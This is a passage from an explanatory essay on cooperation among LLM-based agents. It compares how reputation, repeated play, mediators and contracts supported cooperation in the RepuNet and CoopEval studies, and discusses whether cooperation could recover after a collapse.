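*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system, RepuNet, with 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner in writing and gave it a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with it again. At the end of a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, agents with RepuNet cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% for agents without it. The results were similar in a voluntary energy-saving programme (85% against 19%) and an investment game (98% against 17%).

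The assessments mattered much more than the gossip. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was still 90% without gossip, but it was 46% with gossip and no assessments. About 90% of the gossip was positive, so the agents did little to warn one another about defectors.

Reputation was much less effective in *CoopEval*, where six models played four different games. On a scale from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated), agents that kept the same partners averaged 0.59. Agents that changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record scored 0.32. When they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, the score fell to 0.23.

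The two studies' results may differ because only RepuNet let agents choose their partners. Its agents could cut ties with defectors, and cooperative agents gradually formed clusters that left the defectors isolated. In *CoopEval*, a program assigned partners at random, so an agent's only defence against a defector was to defect. *CoopEval* also told every agent to maximize its own points, while some of RepuNet's agents started with instructions to care about the group.

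Both studies had reputation in place from the start, but it might work poorly after a collapse. Agents in *CoopEval* defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. In a collapsed group, almost every record ends with a defection, so almost everyone would keep defecting. A good record didn't help much either, since agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

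Isolation also makes recovery harder, because an agent that has reformed can improve its rating only if another agent deals with it or speaks well of it. RepuNet may protect a cooperative majority while making it hard for former defectors to return. If every agent has defected, RepuNet could leave no agent willing to deal with another.

### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts can remove the loss that an agent risks by cooperating first. Suppose two agents with the usual payoffs can let a mediator choose their moves. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and will defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates while its partner defects earns 1, the same as if it had defected itself. If the partner delegates too, both earn 3. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, however little the agents trust each other.

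A contract can achieve the same result by changing the payoffs. Suppose both agents accept a rule that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. The defector then ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator with 3 instead of 0. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In *CoopEval*, the agents proposed and voted on mediators, just as they did with contracts. The table compares these arrangements with the others. Its last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

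| Arrangement | What it requires | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same partners, with a record of recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Reliable records that new partners can see | 0.23–0.32 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A third party that acts exactly as announced | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Enforceable payments that depend on each agent's move | 0.80 | 1.00 |

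The simulation gradually replaced models that earned little with models that earned more, so the high scores after selection don't show that uncooperative agents reformed or that the original members could recover. Replacement is an option for someone who runs a group of agents and can change its members.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators did well partly because agents could easily see what to do. With a reputation system, an agent has to guess what a partner's history implies. Tewolde co-led the *CoopEval* study and also warns that it tested only one or two versions of each arrangement. Its reputation systems, for example, gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Contracts weren't always best, since in a stag hunt they were the only arrangement that failed to get GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to cooperate.

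*CoopEval* introduced every arrangement before play began, so it doesn't show whether any of them can restore cooperation after it has collapsed. In theory, contracts and mediators are the most promising because they don't depend on trust between the agents, but the agents still have to adopt them. The study proves that each arrangement can support cooperation among selfish agents, but it is also stable for every agent to reject any contract and defect. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time. Those agents had not previously betrayed one another, and agents that had just been through a collapse might be less willing to agree.

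One stubborn member also makes it harder to choose the right mediator. In the earlier public goods game, one possible mediator contributes for the members only if all four delegate. Each member then has good reason to delegate, but if one refuses anyway, everyone gets 20 tokens instead of 32. Another mediator contributes as soon as three members delegate, so those three earn 24 each even if the fourth refuses. But the fourth then earns 44, so every member would prefer to be the one that stays out.
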